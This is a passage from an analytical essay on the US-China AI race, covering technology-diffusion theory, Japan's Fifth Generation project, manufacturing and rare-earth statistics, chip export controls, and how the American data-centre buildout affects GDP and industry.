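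Ding replies that Japan's challenge was real, because in the early 1990s its GDP per person reached about 85% of the American level and its total GDP reached 71%. But these two figures can't come from the same method of comparing prices. Japan had about half as many people as the United States, so at 85% of American output per person, its economy would have been only about 43% as large. The 71% probably reflects the strength of the yen at the time. Kang is therefore closer to the truth on economic size. Ding's answer is better on productivity, which he set out to explain, since a smaller country can be more productive than a larger one.

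Another explanation for the stagnation is the collapse of Japanese property and share prices at the start of the 1990s. Industries that used computers did much worse than those that made them, which Ding attributes to slow diffusion. The slump may account for part of this gap, because electronics companies could sell abroad while shops and banks depended on a depressed home market.

### Japan's Fifth Generation computers

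Japan also tried to lead in AI itself. In 1982 its Ministry of International Trade and Industry began the Fifth Generation Computer Project to build a new type of computer that would reason from stored knowledge. Its designers chose logic programming, in which a programmer states facts and rules and the computer works out what follows from them. They planned to have many processors do this at once. The ministry also wanted prestige. Shapiro (1992), a computer scientist who evaluated the project as it ended, recalled that the project was meant to refute the accusation that Japan only exploited other countries' ideas.

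The project alarmed the United States. According to a June 1992 *New York Times* story reproduced in Watkins's *The Fifth Generation Project in Japan*, companies formed a research consortium in Texas in response, and the Defense Department began a large programme to develop intelligent systems, including tanks that could steer themselves.

The project cost about ¥54 billion, or roughly $400 million, over 11 years. According to the IPSJ Computer Museum's *Start of the 5th Generation Computer Project for Knowledge-Based Information Processing*, the project produced five models of parallel computer, one with 512 processors, that were the fastest in the world for this kind of work. But the computer industry had moved in another direction, and Japanese companies did not want the technology. The government offered the software free to anyone, including foreigners.

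Shapiro thought the project had met its technical goals but had not shown that its approach was better than others. He blamed this partly on the fact that its applications were developed in an "artificial setup" and not by the people who needed them. Another assessment, *Evaluation of the FGCS Project*, criticised the government for running ten years of basic research like an industrial development project, with phases and milestones fixed in advance.

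The project did have some benefits for skill infrastructure. The *New York Times* reported that it had trained hundreds, perhaps thousands, of engineers in advanced computer science. *A Retrospective and Prospects of the Fifth Generation Computer Project* (Ishikawa, 1993) puts the number of young engineers employed at around 100. Both figures could be right if most of those trained worked for the project's partner companies.

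Because Japan never gained the lead it wanted, the project cannot show whether a lead in AI would have made it more powerful. It is better evidence about rivals' fears, because Americans reacted to Japan's announcement years before anyone could tell whether the technology was useful. Japan also tried to promote diffusion. *Toward the Future*, a working paper from MIT, describes Sigma, a ministry project of the same decade that tried to bring the software tools of large companies to smaller ones. If Ding is right that Japanese industry was slow to make use of computers, Sigma was not enough to change that.

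### How much three cases can prove

Britain should have won the First Industrial Revolution under both theories, so the outcomes of only two of Ding's three cases can help show which theory is right. Someone guessing by coin toss would get both right a quarter of the time. Ding also has evidence from the timing of growth, differences between Japanese industries, and a statistical comparison of software training and computer use across many countries. Still, three cases are too few to separate the effects of training from those of population, markets, natural resources and war.

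The reviewers in the *Asia Policy* roundtable mostly accept that scholars have paid too much attention to leading sectors. Drezner, who once summed up the older theory himself, finds Ding persuasive on this point. His main objection is that Ding's theory works only in hindsight, because nobody can be sure in advance which technologies will become general-purpose. Ding answers that researchers have made progress on this. One method counts how many different technical fields appear among the patents that use a technology's vocabulary. AI does well on any such test, so the objection matters less for AI than for most new technologies.

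Xinyue Wei and Etel Solingen raise a related problem, that Ding doesn't specify which institutions provide effective skill infrastructure and so risks calling them effective because diffusion happened. Ding concedes this, but says that while the institutions have changed form, from night lectures to computer science degrees, they have kept the same function of widening and standardising engineering knowledge. That is a reasonable answer for a historian, but it is of limited use to a government deciding what to fund. Victor Seow, a historian of technology, adds that states decide for themselves what counts as successful adoption, and that their systems often look more coherent from a distance than they are.

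Drezner also complains that the theory leaves out politics. If a technology takes decades to shift the balance of power, few politicians will be in office to see the results of their policies. Ding agrees that this is difficult and suggests it is because the benefits of diffusion are spread among many people, while policies for a leading sector benefit a smaller, more concentrated group. He thinks governments could at least avoid harmful policies, such as turning away Chinese students who would add to America's supply of AI engineers.

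Ding's theory does not automatically favour China. He thinks the United States is well placed to win a race to spread AI, because it has many more universities than China that can train competent AI engineers. He criticises American chip controls as leading-sector thinking, an attempt to monopolise innovations when the country should be spreading them. This criticism is only partly fair, because companies need chips to run AI as well as to develop it, so the controls can also slow its spread through China.

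### Edgerton's case against techno-nationalism

The historian David Edgerton goes further than Ding. He uses "techno-nationalism" to mean the view that the nation is the natural unit for studying technology and that a country's own inventions determine how fast it grows. He argues that the evidence has been against this since the 1960s, when it was already known that countries that spent more on research and development did not generally grow faster.

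Italy overtook Britain in output per head in the 1980s while spending much less on research. Spain had one of Europe's most successful economies in the 1980s and 1990s, though it spent less than 1% of GDP on research. The Soviet Union spent 2.9% of its national product on research in the late 1960s, the same share as the United States, and soon had more scientists and engineers in research than any other country. Yet it had a reputation, perhaps undeserved, for contributing almost nothing new to modern industry.

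Edgerton's explanation is that countries get most of their technology from abroad. Germans invented the petrol-driven car, but by 1914 the United States was easily the largest producer. The Wright brothers were American, but by 1914 Britain, France and Germany had much larger air fleets than the United States.

Poor countries can grow quickly by copying richer ones, so Edgerton's comparisons of fast-growing poor countries with slow-growing rich ones are weak evidence about what invention does for a country already at the frontier. He allows for this, accepting that innovation may drive global growth and making a possible exception for the United States after the Second World War. American inventions promoted American growth then because the country dominated both world innovation and world production.

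People who want America to win the AI race are in effect hoping to repeat that exception. But while the United States dominates frontier AI, it now produces only about a quarter of world output.

Edgerton's criticism also applies to Ding, who names *The Shock of the Old* as an inspiration. Edgerton describes techno-nationalists as treating nations as the units that invent, spread and use technology, and Ding ranks countries by how well they spread it. If American AI spread quickly through American, German and Japanese companies alike, it could make all three countries richer without changing their relative power much.

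### The atomic monopoly

The atomic bomb is a harder case for critics of the race, because it was a single invention with obvious military value. The American monopoly lasted four years, from the first test in July 1945 to the first Soviet test in August 1949. Edgerton describes the Soviet weapon as a near copy of the American plutonium bomb, made possible by spies. Britain's first bomb, tested in 1952, used the same design. The Soviet Union also flew copies of the American B-29 bomber, and its fighters in Korea had British-designed engines.

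The bomb helped end the war with Japan within days, though historians dispute how much it contributed. After that, the nuclear monopoly gave the United States much less power than one might expect. The Soviet Union rejected an American plan for international control of atomic energy in 1946. Communists took power in Czechoslovakia in February 1948. When Soviet forces blockaded West Berlin that June, the United States flew in food and coal. By the time the monopoly ended, communists had almost won the civil war in China.

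The American arsenal was also small, with roughly 50 bombs in mid-1948. Making them required huge uranium and plutonium plants, which had absorbed most of the Manhattan Project's money. The proposed "Manhattan Project" for AGI is therefore named after a project that depended heavily on America's industrial base.

The monopoly may have done more than these events suggest, because it may have deterred a Soviet attack on Western Europe, though nobody can know whether Stalin would have ordered one. American leaders also chose not to attack the Soviet Union before it had a bomb, and a less restrained government might have achieved more with the monopoly. A country with superintelligence might have options that President Truman lacked, such as disabling a rival's laboratories without killing anyone.

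The bomb became even less useful for coercion once both sides had it. Ferguson (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence and Global Security*, recalls Henry Kissinger's 1957 argument that threats of all-out nuclear war were not credible because they risked catastrophe. Ferguson sees a parallel with the AI race and calls for arms control between the United States and China.

### If AI does the engineers' work

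In Ding's theory, technologies spread slowly partly because it takes a long time to train enough engineers. AI might be able to do much of the engineers' work. In the roundtable, Wei and Solingen ask whether this makes AI a special case, because it might drive its own diffusion by replacing workers. Ding does not address the question in his published response.

In the 2025 interview with ECIPE, Ding dated the start of modern AI to 2012, when the program AlexNet won an image-recognition contest and established deep learning as the leading method. He did not expect AI to have a huge effect on productivity before 2030, even in the country that adopts it earliest. If AI took four decades, as electricity did, the effect would come in about 2052, but Ding thinks such lags have shortened somewhat.

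AI agents have since become good enough at programming and research to cast doubt on part of this reasoning. A company with no software engineers could use agents to connect its machines, rewrite its software and train its staff. A country could then rent much of its skill infrastructure, and would need fewer people with computer science degrees. Which countries gained would again depend on whether American companies sold their best models abroad. If they kept the models at home, the country that invented the technology would also have an advantage in spreading it through its economy, and leading-sector theory would be closer to the truth than it was for electricity.

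But a shortage of engineers was only one cause of the delays. Factories benefited from electricity only after changing their layout, which meant scrapping equipment that still worked. Companies also have to change how they organise work, and people who gain from the existing arrangements often oppose this.

Ding also cites a 2015 study by Andrews, Criscuolo and Gal, which found that new technology was reaching leading companies in different countries faster than before, but that the gap between those companies and the rest of the economy had widened within each country. Better communications had evidently done little to remove the obstacles inside ordinary companies. AI that can do an engineer's work might remove more of them. A sharp rise in productivity before 2030 in countries with few trained AI engineers would be strong evidence against Ding's theory.

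## Industrial statistics: factories, minerals, energy and chips

The United States was already the world's largest manufacturer when electricity began to transform factories in the early twentieth century. China is now the largest, so the United States would have to start from a smaller industrial base to turn a lead in AI into economic and military strength.

### Factories and robots

China's share of world manufacturing rose from about 9% in 2001 to 35% in 2020, according to Liza Tobin's *Testimony before the U.S.-China Economic and Security Review Commission* (2025). The American share in 2020 was 12%, Japan's 6% and Germany's 4%. Tobin, a former American policymaker who specialises in Chinese industrial strategy, took these figures from the economist Richard Baldwin.

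The figures measure gross output, the value of everything that factories sell. Value added subtracts the parts and materials they buy. If one Chinese factory sells $60 of parts to another, which turns them into a $100 motor, gross output is $160 but value added is at most $100. Gross output therefore overstates manufacturing in countries like China, whose factories buy many of their parts from one another. China's lead over the United States is roughly two to one in value added, compared with three to one in gross output. The choice of year also affects the comparison, because the pandemic closed factories at different times in different countries.

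The International Federation of Robotics' *Five Million Robots now Operate in Factories Globally* reports that the number of industrial robots in use worldwide rose 9% in 2025 to 5 million. The newest counts for each country are for 2024, when China had 2,027,200 and the United States 393,700, according to *Hedged Bets on the U.S.-China AI Race*, an analysis by the Washington think tank CSIS. China therefore had about 44% of the world's robots and the United States about 9%, but China had only about a quarter more robots per person.

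But the lead is growing quickly. Chinese factories installed 354,000 robots in 2025, or 59% of the world total, while American factories installed almost 38,500. Installations grew fastest in the metal and machinery industry, by 44%, according to Xinhua's *China remains world's largest industrial robot market* (2026). That industry would have to expand greatly in the industrial explosion Binder describes.

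China still buys many of its robots from foreign companies. Chinese suppliers' share of the home market fell from 57% in 2024 to 55% in 2025, because foreign suppliers' installations grew faster.

### Electricity

According to CSIS, China generated about 9,500 terawatt-hours of electricity in 2023, 31.7% of the world total and more than twice American output. CSIS says generation rose by 250 terawatt-hours, or 2.6%, in 2024, but solar power alone added about that much, so total generation probably grew considerably faster.

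For AI, the more useful figure is the power a country can spare for data centres. *Fighting Hubris in AI Strategy* (Goujon, Reynolds and colleagues, 2026), a report from the research firm Rhodium Group, estimates that by 2030 China could power 280 gigawatts of data centres at $80 per megawatt-hour or less, more than double its estimate for the United States. China has recently added about 100 gigawatts of coal power a year, and most of its coal plants run less than half the time.

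Much of this advantage disappears once the efficiency of the chips enters the calculation. Huawei's leading AI system needs 2.5 times as much energy as Nvidia's GB200 system to do the same amount of computing. China's usable supply is therefore

280 ÷ 2.5 = 112 gigawatts,

measured in data centres with Nvidia's efficiency. Goujon and colleagues think this would still be enough to match America's total computing power in 2030. But the comparison uses 2025 hardware. If Nvidia's chips were four times as efficient as Huawei's by then, the figure would fall to 70 gigawatts.

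China has plenty of electricity for AI but too few good chips. American companies have the chips, but face slow permits, long queues to connect to the grid, and shortages of transformers and gas turbines.

### Rhodium's index of the AI stack

Goujon and colleagues divide the AI stack into eight layers and score China against a coalition they call the G7+. It consists of the G7 countries, the rest of the European Union, South Korea, Taiwan, Norway, Australia, Mexico and Israel. Most scores start from a share of world supply:

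score = 4 × share of world supply.

Scores range from 0, for a country or coalition that makes none of a product, to 4, for one that makes all of it. Where possible, the index assigns production by where factories are, not who owns them. For some products, it also includes the size of the home market or the quality of the technology. Goujon and colleagues average the product scores into components, and the components into layers. In semiconductors, for example, the coalition scores 3.5 for manufacturing equipment, 3.7 for materials, 2.0 for older types of chip, 3.6 for the most advanced chips and 3.1 for memory, which average 3.2.

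| Layer | US | Partners | Coalition | China | Rhodium's verdict |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Critical raw materials | 0.1 | 0.2 | 0.3 | 3.0 | China dominant |
| Energy | 0.6 | 0.7 | 1.3 | 1.6 | China leads |
| Semiconductors | 0.7 | 2.5 | 3.2 | 0.6 | Coalition dominant |
| Cloud infrastructure | 3.1 | 0.0 | 3.1 | 0.9 | Coalition dominant |
| AI models | 2.5 | 0.2 | 2.7 | 2.7 | Level |
| Connectivity | 0.5 | 1.8 | 2.3 | 1.7 | Coalition slightly ahead |
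| Connected devices | 0.1 | 1.1 | 1.2 | 2.6 | China dominant |
| Applications and services | 2.9 | 0.2 | 3.1 | 0.8 | Coalition dominant |

The coalition leads in four layers and ties in one. The United States alone leads in only three: cloud infrastructure, applications and, by a tenth of a point, semiconductors. Most of the coalition's strength in chips is in Taiwan, South Korea, Japan and Europe, but America's partners contribute almost nothing to cloud infrastructure or models, so the United States and its partners could not replace each other. Goujon and colleagues consider China the only country with a credible path to making nearly the whole stack by itself.

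The index understates American strength in chips because none of its five semiconductor components scores chip design. Nvidia, for example, designs its processors in the United States and has them made in Taiwan. The tie in AI models is also a misleading measure of the frontier, because the score combines test results, where American models lead, with downloads of open-weight models, where Chinese models do well.

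The published connectivity scores, 2.3 for the coalition and 1.7 for China, do not match the stated method. The scores for the three components (mobile network equipment, undersea cables and the equipment that carries traffic between cities) average 2.6 for the coalition and 1.3 for China, a much larger lead.

A bigger problem is that averages hide bottlenecks. Lithography machines, which print circuits onto silicon, are one of ten products in the equipment score. If China matched the coalition in the other nine, its score would look respectable, but it still could not make the most advanced chips in quantity. Similarly, the dysprosium market is tiny, but a shortage can stop production in much larger industries.

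### Two versions of 2035

Goujon and colleagues also describe two futures, which they present as choices, not predictions.

In "Winning", the United States and its partners buy from one another, share the cost of new mines and factories, and keep Chinese equipment out of sensitive networks. They also agree to raise tariffs together if China cuts off critical materials. The growing gap in compute makes Chinese models too weak to compete on price. The coalition, now level with China in models, comes to lead by 3.4 to 1.8. China still leads in raw materials by 2.5 to 1.3, but it has lost so much of the market that threats to withhold them no longer work.

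In "Game Over", Washington assumes that other countries will accept dependence on American technology, and alienates them with tariffs and threats. Each partner builds its own expensive national stack. China uses its minerals as leverage to get export controls removed. It also sells cheap robots, vehicles and networks to much of the world, and uses the data they collect to improve its AI. China leads in models by 3.1 to 2.7, although the coalition is still slightly ahead in chips.

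"Game Over" assumes that no single AGI moment turns the American lead into self-reinforcing dominance. People who expect an intelligence explosion before 2035 would reject that premise, so the scenario cannot prove them wrong. It is more useful as a warning to people who expect gradual progress but still think the country with the best model will win. "Winning" also depends on a difficult premise, that governments currently imposing tariffs on one another will cooperate closely.

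### China's rare-earth controls

Rare earths are a group of 17 metals. Two of them, dysprosium and terbium, go into nearly all the strong magnets used in electric cars, wind turbines, missiles, robots and chipmaking machines. China refines almost all the world's supply of both.

Beijing had already used other minerals to answer American chip controls. It restricted exports of gallium and germanium in 2023, and in 2024 it generally banned sales of gallium, germanium and antimony to the United States. In April 2025, during a tariff war with the Trump administration, it began to require a licence for each export of seven rare earths, including dysprosium and terbium. Ganglani (2026) reports in *What's at stake for Trump and Xi in Shenzhen* that the resulting shortages threatened factory production in the United States and Europe. Carmakers were among the first to suffer, and Ford stopped making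 its Explorer in Chicago for a week in May 2025 because it could not get enough rare-earth magnets.

In October 2025 China announced much broader controls, which added five rare earths and covered processing technology, battery materials and industrial diamonds. Companies outside China would also need Beijing's permission to export a magnet, or a product containing one, if Chinese dysprosium or terbium made up as little as 0.1% of its contents. Washington has long used the same kind of rule for chips made abroad with American technology. Goujon and colleagues doubt that China could enforce its version widely, but think the threat of enforcing it against selected companies might be enough.

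President Trump first threatened an additional 100% tariff, then negotiated. After meeting President Xi Jinping in South Korea, he lowered tariffs and suspended some US export controls. China paused the October controls, resumed buying soybeans and promised to act against fentanyl ingredients. The United States had also begun to build its own rare-earth supply. In July 2025 the Pentagon bought a stake in MP Materials, which owns the main American rare-earth mine, and guaranteed it a minimum price.

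On 9 November 2026, the day before its pause on new rare earth controls was due to end, China extended it by two months, according to AsiaOne's *China extends suspension of new rare earth controls until January* (2026). A separate pause covers the 2024 export ban on gallium, germanium and antimony, according to Global Times' *China extends suspension of dual-use item export control on strategic metals* (2026). But the licensing rules of April 2025 were never part of the rare earth pause, as Global Rift's *China's Rare-Earth Truce Now Expires January 10* (2026) notes.

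| Chinese control | What it covers | Status in early December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| 2024 ban on sales to the US | Gallium, germanium, antimony, superhard materials | Paused until 27 January 2027 |
| 2024 ban on sales to the US military | All goods with both civilian and military uses | In force |
| April 2025 licences | Seven rare earths, including dysprosium and terbium | In force |
| October 2025 controls | Five more rare earths, processing technology, battery materials, some foreign-made goods | Paused until 10 January 2027 |

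In mid-November, Washington announced a rule requiring data centres anywhere in the world to get a licence before using advanced chips to provide significant computing power to Chinese companies. According to the Bureau of Industry and Security's *BIS Issues Rule Addressing Remote Access to American Super Intelligence Technology* (2026), the rule aims to stop companies from using foreign data centres to get around existing controls. It also requires licences to ship such chips to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Brazil and Thailand, with an exception for many American-owned buyers, according to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026).

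The rule took effect on 19 November, the day Trump and Xi met in Shenzhen. The meeting was friendly but left the disputes over AI chips and export controls unresolved, as Ng (2026) reports in *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger*.

### Magnets against chips

China's controls on minerals work faster than American controls on chips. A car factory without magnets can stop within weeks, while a Chinese AI company that cannot buy new chips keeps using its old ones and falls behind gradually. The mineral controls helped China win lower tariffs within months, but years of chip controls have not persuaded Beijing to change its policies.

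The chip controls were meant mainly to limit China's compute rather than to persuade, and Chinese developers say the limits are affecting them. Goujon and colleagues cite a reported remark by DeepSeek's founder, Liang Wenfeng, that the largest American models use 800 billion parameters at a time while Chinese developers are stuck at tens of billions. Liang blamed a lack of compute, which also makes it harder to run experiments and attract researchers.

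China will struggle to make up the shortage itself. The Taiwanese company TSMC has more than 11 times as much capacity for the most advanced chips as Huawei and its manufacturing partner SMIC have for their best ones. Goujon and colleagues estimate that China could make the processors for between 1.2 million and just over 6 million Huawei AI chips in 2027. Nvidia shipped 6 million of its more powerful Blackwell chips in the year to September 2025. China may be unable to complete even 1.2 million chips, because each one also needs high-bandwidth memory. Two South Korean companies and one American company control that market, and American rules bar sales to China.

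Both kinds of dependence will take years to end. New rare-earth mines outside China take about eight years to open on average, according to the International Energy Agency. China is the leading refiner of 19 of the 20 strategic minerals the agency examined, and since 2020 it has accounted for about 90% of the growth in world supplies of cobalt, graphite and rare earths. Foreign companies still supply about three-quarters of the equipment in China's chip factories, but their sales there have been falling slightly since mid-2024, while those of China's five largest toolmakers have grown by 36% a year. China seems to be reducing its dependence faster than the United States is reducing its own.

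The United States also needs more help from other countries to use its leverage than China does. China can restrict magnets by itself, but the best lithography machines come from the Netherlands, and other essential tools and materials come from Japan. A bill before Congress, the MATCH Act, would press both countries to stop repairing advanced equipment already installed in China. If repairs stopped, Chinese factories could lose much of their existing capacity as machines wore out. China could respond by withholding tungsten, molybdenum or magnets, which the makers of that equipment need.

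American leadership in AI therefore depends partly on Chinese materials. Data centres need large amounts of fibre-optic cable, and the core of each fibre contains germanium. China produces about 79% of the world's germanium. The United States, Canada and Belgium also have producers, and the largest cloud companies could afford to pay them well, but expanding production would take time. If AGI arrives within a few years, China will probably still have this leverage, and the United States will probably still lead in chips.

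### Tobin's case

Tobin's testimony argues that manufacturing is China's key strategic advantage and central to its challenge to American power. One reason is that China could out-produce the United States in a long war. The other is that Tobin thinks AI is merging with physical industry, so the countries that make things will decide how the technology develops, which inventions reach large-scale production and who can buy them. A country with excellent software but few factories would have to apply its software in other countries' factories.

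Tobin argues that China reached this position through "brute force economics" rather than ordinary competition. The term describes how Beijing combines subsidies, state companies, pressure on smaller countries and access to its huge market to help Chinese companies dominate strategic industries. The latest goal is to dominate the tools of production, the machines and materials that everyone else needs to manufacture goods. In 2016, for example, the government planned for China to make 150,000 industrial robots a year by 2020, and the country made 237,000.

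Newer industries support the argument. DJI became the world's dominant maker of small drones because its engineers in Shenzhen could get components nearby, try new designs quickly and keep cutting costs. Humanoid robots may follow the same path. Goujon and colleagues cite an estimate that Chinese companies make up 63% of the supply chain for humanoid robots. They also cite Morgan Stanley's calculation that a version of Tesla's Optimus robot would cost $46,000 with Chinese parts and $131,000 without them.

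In testimony, Tobin treats AI and industry as goals to pursue together. Tobin supports strict controls on chips, calling them "a speed bump, not a moat", and sees American software as a chance to rebuild manufacturing. But only 12% of American factories use advanced robotics, and 98% of American manufacturers are small or medium-sized companies, many of which struggle to pay for new equipment. Tobin therefore wants public support to help these companies adopt technology, more workers with industrial skills, and a trading system in which democracies favour one another.

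Shares of production overstate China's power in one respect, because many Chinese factories assemble products for foreign brands, which keep much of the profit. In peacetime, Apple may gain more from an iPhone than the factory that assembles it. But China has kept assembly work even as its wages have risen to more than twice Vietnam's. Despite years of efforts to move production elsewhere, its share of world smartphone exports fell only from 50% in 2017 to 47% in 2023.

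### Too many factories?

China's industrial strength comes with large costs. CSIS reports that about 80% of the competition for subsidies takes place at the local level, where many governments support companies in the same industries. The companies build more capacity than they can use profitably and cut prices to keep their factories busy. Total profits in the electric-vehicle industry fell 33% between 2017 and 2024, and China's government has begun to investigate the price wars.

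Excess capacity also makes China depend on foreign customers. Goujon and colleagues argue that China's home market cannot absorb everything produced under its industrial policy. If the United States, Europe and Japan all blocked the same Chinese goods, many factories would stand partly idle, and companies would have less money for research. This would hurt China more than American tariffs alone, which mostly divert its goods to other markets. Tobin acknowledges that China faces slower growth, a shrinking workforce and less access to foreign technology.

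These weaknesses matter less in a contest for power than they would for a company. An unprofitable factory can still make drones in a war, and below-cost exports can bankrupt foreign competitors, leaving their countries dependent on China. Goujon and colleagues warn that without coordinated defences, the United States and its partners could lose ground to such exports in older types of chip, which are essential to cars and robots. China's share of world production of these chips rose from about 17% in 2015 to 40% in 2025, and they project roughly half by 2030. They also forecast that Chinese consumption will grow by about twice as many dollars as American consumption between 2025 and 2035, which would let China sell more of its output at home.

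### Will better AI make factories matter less?

Most of these statistics come from an economy in which AI does little physical work. More capable AI could shift the balance towards the United States by raising the value of computing power. Goujon and colleagues note that this is especially so if AI can improve itself. But if cheap open-weight models become good enough for most work, the profits will move to devices and networks, where China is stronger.

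Better AI would also make expensive factories easier to justify. Suppose a robot could replace a worker who costs $30 an hour, around the clock, as in Binder's example. The Optimus with Chinese parts would pay for itself in

46,000 / (30 × 24) ≈ 64 days,

and the one without them in

131,000 / (30 × 24) ≈ 182 days.

Electricity, repairs and computing would lengthen both periods. But a machine that earns back its price in six months is an excellent investment, so China's lower costs would no longer determine where companies build robots. Today's robots are less capable and might do a tenth as much useful work, so by the same calculation they would take nearly two years to earn back their price with Chinese parts and five years without.

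This helps only if someone outside China can make the parts. If China stopped exporting magnets and motors, American companies could not buy enough of them at any price until new mines, refineries and factories opened. A superintelligence might shorten the wait by designing motors that need no rare earths, but someone would still have to build factories to make them.

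## Investment statistics: is the AI buildout rebuilding industry?

American companies are investing heavily, but less and less of the money is going into factories. *The AI Boom's Two Engines* (Furman, 2026) reports that business investment has reached its largest share of GDP since 1982. But spending on factory construction, adjusted for building costs, fell 22% over the past year. Supporters of the AI buildout say data centres will revive industry by creating demand for power plants, grid equipment, chips and building workers. Critics say data centres take money, electricity and workers that other industries need.

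### How much the United States is spending

Furman, a former economic adviser to President Obama, estimates that the United States spends about $840 billion a year, or 2.5% of GDP, on data centres and the computers and communications equipment inside them. That is already a larger share of GDP than the telecoms and fibre boom reached in the late 1990s.

Other totals differ because they count different things. Goldman Sachs puts American investment in AI hardware at $697 billion above its 2022 level, or 2.1% of GDP (Lichtenberg, 2026, *Goldman crunches the layoff math*). Furman puts the extra spending at 1.3% of GDP because he counts only spending above the 2015–2022 trend. The largest cloud companies plan to spend $775 billion on AI in 2026, up from $235 billion in 2024 (Newton, 2026, *Follow the Money*), but some of their data centres are abroad.

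Buildings are a small part of the total, and most of the rest is spent on equipment. Data centre construction was running at $85 billion a year in August, according to EconoTimes' *U.S. Data Center Construction Rises 73.2% as Other Private Construction Falls* (2026).

### Where the equipment comes from

GDP measures what a country produces, so statisticians subtract imports:

GDP = consumption + investment + government spending + exports − imports.

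If a company spends $100 on a server made entirely abroad, investment and imports both rise by $100 and GDP does not change. Furman assumes that about 90% of the extra spending on computers goes on imports, along with 80% of the spending on communications equipment and 10% of the spending on construction. That averages about 75%, and he thinks the true share could be higher. The direct addition to GDP is therefore roughly

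1.3% × (1 − 0.75) ≈ 0.3%.

Furman gets almost the same answer from the Federal Reserve's main model of the American economy, which also allows for changes in interest rates and consumer spending. In that model, the buildout had raised GDP by about 0.3% and lowered unemployment by about 0.1 percentage points by the third quarter of 2026. The accompanying rise in share prices roughly doubled the effect on GDP.

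AI investment's net contribution to US growth is much smaller than some headlines suggest. The economy grew at an annual rate of 4.3% in the third quarter, partly because of investment, according to the Bureau of Economic Analysis' *GDP (Second Estimate) and Corporate Profits, 3rd Quarter 2026* (2026). But imports of computers and chips subtracted about as much from growth as investment in computers and software added, according to a calculation in Econbrowser's *Accounting for AI Expenditures and Imports, Revised* (2026). The calculation leaves out the construction of data centres and power stations, which is mostly domestic.

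The finance professor Stijn Van Nieuwerburgh has gone much further, telling Columbia Business School, "We’d basically be in a recession right now without data centers". This claim is more plausible for the last quarter of 2025, when the economy grew at an annual rate of only 0.2%, than for late 2026. In Furman's simulation, even if the boom ended and the gains in AI shares disappeared, growth would fall by only about half a percentage point in the first year.

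The United States benefits from the buildout even though it imports the equipment. It gets most of the world's compute, and American companies such as Nvidia earn much of the profit. But the factories that make the equipment, and the workers who learn from making it, are mostly in other countries, so a large part of the buildout is expanding Asia's industrial base.

### What the buildout adds at home

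Stephen Moore of the Committee to Unleash Prosperity, a free-market group, makes the strongest claim for data centres. In *Data Centers Are Now Biggest Source of New Blue-Collar Jobs* (2026), he calls them "the key to the reindustrialization of America". He is right that they have created a lot of work. Goldman Sachs estimates that construction jobs exposed to data centres have risen 319,000 above trend since 2022. Its June estimate was 212,000.

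Goldman measures these jobs against the trend in construction employment generally, so the figure could rise without any new jobs being created, if data centres were only hiring workers away from other building sites. Most of the jobs are also temporary. A large data centre can need thousands of workers during construction but often employs only dozens to a few hundred once it is running, according to *How many jobs do data centers create?* (Skinner, 2026).

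The buildout would do more for industry if it created lasting demand for American factories, and electrical equipment shows some signs of this. Sen (2026), in *The AI Buildout Is Now What's Powering the Job Market*, finds that four industries tied to data centres and utilities account for essentially all of the net growth in construction and manufacturing jobs this year. Three are kinds of construction, and the fourth makes electrical equipment, appliances and components, including some that a modern grid needs.

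Other manufacturers have gained little. In November, makers of fabricated metals, computers and electronics added a combined 6,500 jobs, in a manufacturing sector that employs more than 12 million people. One month's figures are noisy, but the pattern Sen describes covers most of a year.

Power plants could be the most useful thing the buildout leaves behind, because factories can use the same electricity as data centres. Spending on power construction, which includes oil and gas, rose 6% over the past year after adjusting for costs. Furman thinks some of this is probably for data centres. The increase is modest for a country whose companies say electricity is holding them back. New capacity will help manufacturers only if data centres do not use all of it.

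### Are data centres displacing factories?

Data-centre construction rose 73% in the year to August, while all other private construction fell 5.3%. The annual rate of spending rose by $36 billion for data centres and fell by $88 billion for other private construction. Even if all the data-centre growth came from builders switching from other projects, that would explain less than half of the fall.

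The economist Paul Krugman proposes a less direct cause in *AI Versus Everything Else* (2026). When an economy is close to full employment, he argues, a surge of spending by one industry pushes up interest rates for everyone. Economists call this crowding out and usually attribute it to government borrowing. Companies that buy AI chips are not very sensitive to interest rates, because the chips lose their value quickly and must pay for themselves within a few years. Borrowing costs matter much more for factories and houses, which last for decades.

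AI companies have also begun to compete more directly for loans. They used to pay for most of their data centres out of profits, but their bond sales passed $100 billion in 2025, according to the BIS's *Financing the AI infrastructure boom* (2026).

Krugman contrasts this boom with the technology boom of the 1990s, when other investment also rose and foreign investors supplied much of the money. A country can draw in more net foreign capital only by running a larger trade deficit, and Furman finds that the overall American trade balance has hardly changed. Imports for the AI buildout surged, but the rest of the deficit shrank. This supports Krugman's contrast, though the trade balance may be starting to change, since the goods deficit widened from $135 billion in September to $150 billion in October.

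The economist Alex Tabarrok replies that nobody can tell from construction figures what companies would have built without the AI boom. According to EconoTimes, he offers tariffs, uncertainty and fading subsidies as other possible explanations for the weakness. Fading subsidies are especially plausible for factories, because the CHIPS Act and clean-energy subsidies of 2022 set off a wave of factory building that was bound to subside as companies finished the plants.

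Construction spending on offices and warehouses, which received no such subsidies, fell by 13%. If high interest rates and general weakness caused a similar fall in factory construction, something specific to factories caused the remaining nine or so percentage points. This is only a rough estimate, because remote work has hurt offices and tariffs may have hurt warehouses. Other factors also affect interest rates. The fighting with Iran has raised energy prices, and inflation reached 3.8% in October.

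Other investment has stagnated but has not collapsed. Between the second quarters of 2023 and 2026, private fixed investment rose from $4.14 trillion to $4.65 trillion a year, adjusted for inflation. Information-processing equipment and software accounted for the whole increase, rising from $1.21 trillion to $1.76 trillion. Everything else stayed at about $2.9 trillion while the economy grew, so its share of GDP fell. (These subtractions are approximate because the figures are adjusted for inflation.)

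### Workers, equipment and electricity

Most contractors without data-centre work report having fewer orders than they could fill. If data centres were taking workers from other projects, these contractors should have more orders than they can fill. *Construction backlog growth streak snapped in October* (Obando, 2026) quotes the chief economist of a builders' association, who blamed a fall in contractors' backlogs on worsening prospects for the 88% who have no data-centre work. *Construction's latest economic reports reveal less confidence despite more work* (Obando, 2026) attributes contractors' pessimism to high costs and slow demand outside data centres.

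Job openings in construction also fell in August, according to NAHB's *Data Center Boom Helps Offset Softer Construction Hiring* (2026). A general shortage of building workers therefore seems unlikely to explain the fall in factory construction. Krugman's explanation predicts slow demand, because high interest rates discourage customers from ordering buildings. Shortages of particular skills, such as high-voltage electrical work, could still delay some projects. The Associated General Contractors of America's *Construction Spending Climbs in August From July but Trails Year-ago Level* (2026) lists limited labour among the threats to growth.

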